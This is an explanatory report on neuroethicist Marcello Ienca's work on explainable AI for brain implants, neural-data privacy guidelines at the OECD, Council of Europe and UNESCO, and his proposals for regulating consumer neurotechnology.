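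*Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI* (Schopp, D'Imperio et al., 2026), on which Ienca is the last author, argues that this mismatch helps explain why so few developers offer explanations. An earlier interview study by Schopp, Starke and Ienca found that most clinicians did not want a full account of the algorithm. They wanted to know how a brain signal related to a symptom, or what a new setting would do to the patient. The 2026 paper therefore proposes that developers fit each explanation to its user. They would give regulators documentation of the whole model, clinicians a prediction with its margin of uncertainty, and patients a short reason that helps them decide whether to consent.

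The paper applies this to the Summit RC+S, an experimental implant by the manufacturer Medtronic that both records and stimulates the brain. The proposed addition, NeuroXplain, is a dashboard for the doctor, and it would work roughly as follows:

1. The implant records brain signals, which the system encrypts, checks for faults and stores with the time, the patient's activity and the current settings.
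2. The AI recommends new settings. The dashboard shows the inputs, the expected benefit, possible side effects and whether published evidence supports the change.
3. The doctor accepts or overrules the recommendation, and can mark it "clinically plausible", "unclear" or "irrelevant".
4. The system records every agreement and disagreement, and engineers use the disagreements to retrain the AI.

Patients could always switch the device off, and their own controller would show the state of the therapy in plain language.

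So far NeuroXplain is a design with a mock-up that displays invented data. Schopp and colleagues say that trials should measure whether explanations improve decisions. That is the right test, but nobody has yet run it for this system. They don't discuss a risk in the third and fourth steps. If engineers retrain the AI on doctors' judgments of what is plausible, it may learn to repeat their habits, including mistaken ones, and then look more reliable because it agrees with them more often. Checking its recommendations against patients' later symptoms would guard against this.

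The design also explains less to patients than it should, given the paper's own argument. Schopp and colleagues cite evidence that patients feel a greater need for explanations than clinicians do, because an AI they can't understand seems to undermine their autonomy and informed consent. Yet NeuroXplain shows nearly all its explanations on the doctor's screen. The paper's reason is that patients, depending on their condition, should not have to make decisions about the stimulation method. That is sensible for someone in a severe depressive episode, but it is a weaker reason for telling a well-informed Parkinson's patient only that the therapy is on.

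Ienca's Bavarian research funding paid for the study. Schopp's employer, Boston Consulting Group, paid for her doctoral scholarship. Ienca declared that he sits on the ethics board of IDUN Technologies, which makes earbuds that record EEG. The dashboard is for a different company's implant, so neither tie gives an obvious reason to doubt the argument.

### Privacy and decoding

In the TUM interview *Why we need Neuroethics*, Ienca said he was working with the university's computer scientists on transparent AI for neurotechnology and on ways to process neural data while preserving privacy. NeuroXplain shows how hard it is to achieve both transparency and privacy. Its designers would ideally record brain activity around the clock and link it to the patient's health records, because more data improve the explanations. They also want the data encrypted, access restricted by role and cloud storage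 avoided where possible. Those measures protect the recordings from outsiders but don't reduce the amount of data that could be stolen or misused. Under the principle of proportionality, which Ienca had applied to pandemic apps, a hospital would have to show that it needs the night-time recordings too.

The paper also calls for technicians to anonymise raw neural data so that nobody can identify the patient. Removing names may not be enough, because in the experiment Ienca and Andorno had cited, a computer identified volunteers by their brain responses. According to Ienca's slides, a 2025 paper he wrote with Giacomo Valle and Stanisa Raspopovic found that few clinical trials of implanted devices test for cybersecurity or software bias, almost a decade after he warned about brain-hacking.

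Two newer projects concern the decoding of brain signals, in which software infers from neural activity what a person is trying to say or do. Ienca leads a focus area of TransforM, a TUM research cluster on how technologies such as AI and robotics change society. TUM's job advertisement *Postdoctoral Researcher Neuroethics* describes a project there called NeuroTranslate, on "embedded ethics" for neural decoding that is trustworthy, legitimate and fair. Embedded ethics means that ethicists work inside a technical team while it builds the system, much as Ienca recommended for assistive devices in 2017.

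He also coordinates the NeuroAI ELSA Observatory, which runs from 2026 to 2029 and is funded by the German research ministry. His partners are Soekadar, the Augsburg ethicist Ruth Horn and Francesca Santoro. They will study AI in medical brain interfaces and "neuromorphic" computers, which are modeled on the brain, according to the University of Augsburg's *NEO*. Such chips could run AI inside an implant on very little power, which might ease one of the hardware limits that Ienca blames for the lack of explanations. The team plans case studies and a practical toolkit, and Horn is responsible for including the views of the people affected. Ienca's group is also drafting a toolkit on the governance of brain data, based on a workshop that TUM hosted in July 2026, according to the International Brain Initiative's *Operationalizing Responsible AI Processing of Brain Data* (2026).

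## Whom has he advised, and what rules does he favour for AI and neurotechnology?

Ienca has advised the OECD, the Council of Europe and UNESCO on neurotechnology. He wrote some of the resulting texts himself and was one of many contributors to others. None of these texts is legally binding.

| Body | Ienca's part | Text | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Member of the neurotechnology steering group from 2018 | Recommendation on neurotechnology (2019) | Adopted, not binding |
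| Council of Europe, AI committee | Co-author with Vayena | Report on AI ethics guidelines (2020) | Expert study |
| Council of Europe, bioethics committee | Author | Report on neurotechnology and human rights (2021) | Expert study |
| Council of Europe, data protection committee | Co-author with Eduardo Bertoni, then adviser on the guidelines | Report on neural data (2024) and guidelines | Guidelines still in draft in June 2026 |
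| UNESCO | Member of the expert group | Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology (2025) | Adopted, not binding |

### The OECD and the bioethics committee

In his interview with TUM, Ienca said that he had contributed to the OECD's 2019 guidelines and that companies had helped to develop them. The nine principles call on governments and companies to assess the safety of neurotechnology, protect personal brain data and watch for misuse, among other things. The guidelines are an OECD recommendation, so governments that adhere to them make a political commitment that courts cannot enforce.

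His 2021 report for the Council of Europe covered human rights problems common to different medical uses of neurotechnology. The Council's bioethics committee has since concentrated on whether the law needs new rights. The Council's *Neurotechnologies* page lists a 2022 round table on that question and an October 2025 analysis of existing European human rights law by Andorno, Ienca's co-author on neurorights. According to the Council, the report of a November 2025 workshop emphasised that the European Convention on Human Rights is a "living instrument", meaning that judges can interpret it to fit new circumstances. This is consistent with Ienca's preference, since 2021, for reinterpreting existing rights before considering new ones.

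### Guidelines for neural data

Ienca has had more say over the Council's data protection work. The Council's data protection treaty, Convention 108, binds the states that ratify it. An updated version, Convention 108+, had 34 ratifications by June 2026 but was not yet in force.

Ienca and Bertoni, of American University's law school in Washington, presented their report to the treaty's committee in June 2024. They described the current and possible future capabilities of devices that record or stimulate the nervous system, reviewed attempts to regulate them, and proposed ways to protect mental privacy. The updated convention already offers a sound framework for this, according to the summary in the Council of Europe's *Expert report on the privacy and data protection implication* (2024). The remaining task was to work out what the convention's general principles require for brain data.

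The first version of the guidelines, the Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on the use of Neurotechnology and Neural Data* (2024), followed that October. It was mostly an outline, based on the two experts' report. Under it, people would have rights to see, correct and delete their neural data, and to object to important decisions based on automated processing alone. It also contains a good deal of Ienca's earlier work. In 2022, he and a Dutch expert had introduced the "mental data protection impact assessment", a version of the usual privacy check designed for neurotechnology, and it has its own chapter in the outline. Several headings in the part for developers, such as "Enabling Societal Deliberation", closely match principles in the OECD recommendation.

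By February 2026 the outline had become a full text, the Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Data Protection in the context of neuroscience and neurotechnologies* (2026). Its main recommendations are:

- **Legislators** should define in law the purposes for which anyone may process neural data. They should also consider banning neuromarketing, behavioural profiling and manipulation aimed at children or vulnerable people.
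- **Supervisory authorities** should give opinions on high-risk processing and help with impact assessments, and governments should give them enough money and trained staff to do so.
- **Developers** should assess the risks at every stage, encrypt the data, use AI that people can understand, hire independent auditors and give users a way to complain.

The guidelines would not be binding, and the drafters acknowledge that each country decides whether to regulate. But some of the duties, including the privacy impact assessment, come from the updated convention and will bind its parties once it takes effect.

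The February text still contained rival wordings on whether neural data are inherently sensitive or may be sensitive depending on the context. If all neural data are inherently sensitive, a wristband that picks up nerve signals to the hand needs the same extra safeguards as a scanner that reconstructs what someone is looking at. Ienca prefers to regulate what analysts infer from data, and the draft goes some way towards this by naming four kinds of inference that carry higher risks: decoding images or words from brain activity, detecting emotions, predicting neurological or psychiatric illness, and predicting intentions or behaviour.

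A bracketed final chapter, meant to help researchers, would speed up approval for studies that use anonymised neural data. This fits badly with the introduction, where the drafters warn that someone may be able to re-identify people from such data. They require "adequate safeguards" for the faster route, but how much protection this gives depends on what the safeguards are.

The committee had not adopted the guidelines when it met in June 2026. Its agenda listed a proposal from the experts separately from the new draft, and it told its secretariat to prepare another version taking account of both documents and the delegations' comments. It planned to adopt that version at its meeting of 18–20 November, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026). Public records in early December did not make clear whether it had. The same report names Alessandra Pierucci, of Italy's data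 protection authority, as rapporteur for the guidelines and Ienca as an expert, although TUM has described him as both. Ienca advises on the text, but the national delegations decide what goes into it.

### UNESCO's recommendation

Ienca was one of many people who advised UNESCO. The French scientist Hervé Chneiweiss and the American law professor Nita Farahany chaired its expert group, which drew on more than 8,000 contributions from governments, companies, academics and civil society. UNESCO sent the group's first draft to its member states in September 2024. Government delegates revised it in May 2025, as the International Brain Initiative's *Dr. Alfred K. Njamnshi participates at UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics* (2025) recounts. The General Conference adopted the final text in November 2025, and it took effect on the 12th.

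According to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*, the recommendation calls on governments to pass national rules that protect mental privacy, ensure fair access to therapeutic devices, and prevent misuse by companies and employers. It also warns of products that influence behaviour or make users dependent. In an announcement reprinted in Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology*, Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, acknowledged that the principles would have no effect without national legislation.

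International consensus is a weak point in Ienca and Andorno's case for neurorights. By adopting the text, UNESCO's member states have endorsed mental privacy as an aim. That is real evidence of consensus, though governments agree more readily to non-binding texts.

TUM's *Brain implants* (2025) says Ienca advised the European Commission and UNESCO on drafts of a legal basis for regulating brain-computer interfaces. It doesn't identify the Commission's draft, and the UNESCO text is not a law. The call for an "AI/BCI Act" on the same page comes from two journalists who interviewed him.

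### Two leadership posts

Ienca and Joseph Fins of Weill Cornell Medicine co-lead the neuroethics working group of the International Brain Initiative, which links large brain research programmes around the world. The group's members include Chandler, who coordinated HYBRIDMINDS, and Chneiweiss. According to the initiative's *Neuroethics Working Group*, the members want to study neglected subjects such as global access to neurotechnology, neurodivergence, bias in brain datasets and the field's environmental effects. They also want a set of rules for brain data that is compatible with the laws governing every participating programme. In March 2026 the group and the ethics committee of EBRAINS, a European digital infrastructure for brain research, published a guide to protecting one's own brain data.

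Ienca became president of the International Neuroethics Society on 1 June 2026, succeeding Debra Mathews, as announced in the society's *New and returning appointees to the Board of Directors* (2026). He is its eighth president and the first from continental Europe. He joined the society in 2014 and its board in 2023, and he helped organise its 2025 conference in Munich, the society's first annual meeting in Europe.

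According to TUM's *Marcello Ienca elected President of the International Neuroethics Society* (2025), he aims to involve emerging research communities around the world, bring neuroethicists closer to people working on AI ethics, data governance and human rights, and promote mentoring between generations. He also wants users to take part in designing devices. These aims have no specific targets, so it will be hard to judge how far he has succeeded by the end of his two-year term. The society appointed researchers from Japan and Africa to its board in 2026, but their terms began before his presidency.

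Some people have served on several of these bodies. Chneiweiss co-chaired UNESCO's expert group and belongs to Ienca's working group. Olivia Matshabane, who leads a neuroethics research group in Africa, sat on the UNESCO group and is now on the society's board. This overlap is unsurprising in a small field, but it means that similar language in the international texts does not independently confirm that the ideas are right.

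### AI, companies and the call for a pause

In March 2023 hundreds of people, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, 2023). Less than three weeks later Ienca published a two-page comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Don't pause giant AI for the wrong reasons*. The title objects to the reasons for a pause but leaves open whether there could be better ones.

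His eight references include Timnit Gebru and colleagues' reply to the letter, which they thought distracted from harm that AI was already doing. He also cites a report on how regulators of synthetic biology can anticipate new risks and adjust their rules, and a work on embedded ethics. Citing a work doesn't mean he agrees with it, but the last two are close to methods he has recommended elsewhere.

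He argued more fully for early action in the interview with TUM, soon after Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, announced its first human patient. He said society had dealt with AI "only" reactively, responding to technologies that already existed, but was acting in advance on neurotechnology, and he gave the OECD guidelines as an example.

This is more convincing for some devices than for others. Laura Bernáez Timón of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, told Germany's national ethics council that the number of consumer neurotechnology companies had grown from about 40 to about 150 in a decade. Consumer companies have outnumbered medical ones since 2018, the year before the OECD acted. Governments still have time to write rules for implants for healthy people or software that decodes thoughts in detail, but they are already late for headbands that claim to measure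 stress or attention.

Ienca compared parts of the private sector to the "Old Wild West" and said Neuralink seemed to have no interest in ethics. He added that many other companies had set up ethics councils. He sits on the one at IDUN Technologies. Asked whether new laws were unnecessary, he said Europe could pass laws on which products may be sold, but that "compulsion is not always the only solution". He argued that companies also have their own reasons to behave well, because a scandal like Cambridge Analytica, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data, would devastate the whole field.

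That argument is incomplete, because if one company's scandal damages every company, the careful ones suffer for a careless rival's conduct while the rival keeps whatever it earned by cutting corners. The shared interest in avoiding a scandal is therefore a good reason for the industry to want common rules, but a weaker reason to trust each company to follow them voluntarily.

### What he told Germany's ethics council

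Ienca was more willing to restrict products in March 2026, when he was one of seven experts at the council's hearing on neurotechnology. According to the Deutscher Ethikrat's transcript, he mainly argued that regulators should treat medical and non-medical uses very differently. He called medical neurotechnology an important source of innovation and a field in which Europe can still compete with the United States and China. Non-medical products, he said, often rest on doubtful science, have so far produced little innovation and bring new risks.

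He sees these products as an extension of the data economy. Technology companies already use indirect evidence, such as online behaviour, to predict what people want, and brain recordings would add more direct signals. He expects neurotechnology's "ChatGPT moment" to come when companies build the technology into things people already use, and notes that Apple has patented EEG sensors for its AirPods. He also said that his 2018 market review had found that most consumer devices sent data over unprotected channels.

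Ienca's slides set out a strict rule for non-medical products that record or infer mental states. Regulators should restrict them by default and allow a use only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. There is a demonstrable and legitimate need for it.
2. No less intrusive alternative exists.
3. Someone independent has assessed its effects on human rights and data protection.

He now wants binding oversight to back this up, though he may once have relied on soft law alone. The rule is easy to apply to one of his own examples, a headset that the American company BrainCo tried out in Chinese primary schools. It shows a green light when a child is concentrating and a red light when the child is distracted. A teacher can usually tell by looking, which is less intrusive.

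The answer is less clear for an adult who buys a meditation headband, because Ienca's slides don't define "need". The rule would ban almost every consumer product if "need" means something like medical or safety necessity, but it would restrict very little if the buyer's own wish is enough.

Sorting medical products from non-medical ones is also difficult. Bernáez Timón told the council that a device's legal category often depends on how the company advertises it. A seller can avoid the medical rules by claiming that a product "supports" mental health rather than treats an illness. In her team's study of 100 wellness companies, roughly half did not clearly disclose that their products lacked medical certification, and nearly 40% gave no evidence for their claims. Ienca's proposal might instead encourage companies to present wellness gadgets as medical to escape the restriction. His separate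 criteria for medical uses include a demonstrable therapeutic purpose, but they would help only if regulators checked the evidence.

Ienca also wants the law to focus less on raw data and more on what AI infers from it. He argued that the EU's data protection regulation and Chile's rules, by concentrating on raw data, burden legitimate brain research while leaving commercial uses too free. Companies can also draw intrusive conclusions about emotions from faces, without any brain recording. He noted that the EU's AI Act covers emotion recognition in certain non-medical settings but does not expressly cover software that decodes thoughts or intentions.

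Philipp Kellmeyer, a researcher at the University of Mannheim, agreed that regulators should look at purposes and risks instead of types of data. Bublitz partly agreed, but wanted the EU to start by adding neural data to its list of specially protected categories. Bublitz's rule would be easier to check, because an inspector can find out fairly easily whether a company holds brain recordings, whereas the inferences take place inside its software. Ienca listed the difficulty of tracing and checking such inferences among the field's current problems, so a law based on them would need auditors with access to the companies' models.

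Ienca also discussed military uses. He said that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was the world's largest funder of neurotechnology, but that much of the information was classified. He mentioned that some people want to bring neurotechnology under the Geneva Conventions, but did not say whether he agreed.

### Soft law or bans?

Bublitz and Kellmeyer also defended their proposed moratorium on non-medical implants. Bublitz argued that the psychological effects of such devices are subtle, and that developing ways to measure them would be expensive and require the companies' cooperation. A moratorium would give companies a reason to cooperate, since they could not sell the implants until the research was done. Although he was not answering Ienca, his argument is a serious objection to relying on soft law, because a company can ignore a recommendation and keep selling.

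In his slides, Ienca divides governance into several levels, including voluntary standards, soft law and binding law. An IEEE working group, for example, is writing voluntary standards for neurotechnology developers. Guidelines can come before legislation and give legislators definitions and tests to use later. The Convention 108 guidelines might work this way, but two years after the experts' report the draft was still unfinished, and the products had stayed on sale.

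The two men differ more sharply over whether some uses should be off limits. Bublitz wants to give freedom of thought absolute protection, so that no other goal could justify reading someone's thoughts against their will. He would count even detecting whether a person is daydreaming or doing sums as reading thoughts. Ienca's conditions allow for exceptions. He told the council that some state-backed companies in China reportedly require workers in nuclear plant safety to wear EEG headsets. His conditions might permit this if no milder method detected dangerous lapses of attention as well, but Bublitz's principle would rule it out for any worker who had not freely agreed. Many people would probably side with Ienca about a nuclear plant. However, employers of lorry drivers or crane operators could also argue safety, and regulators would have to decide case by case whether monitoring was necessary.
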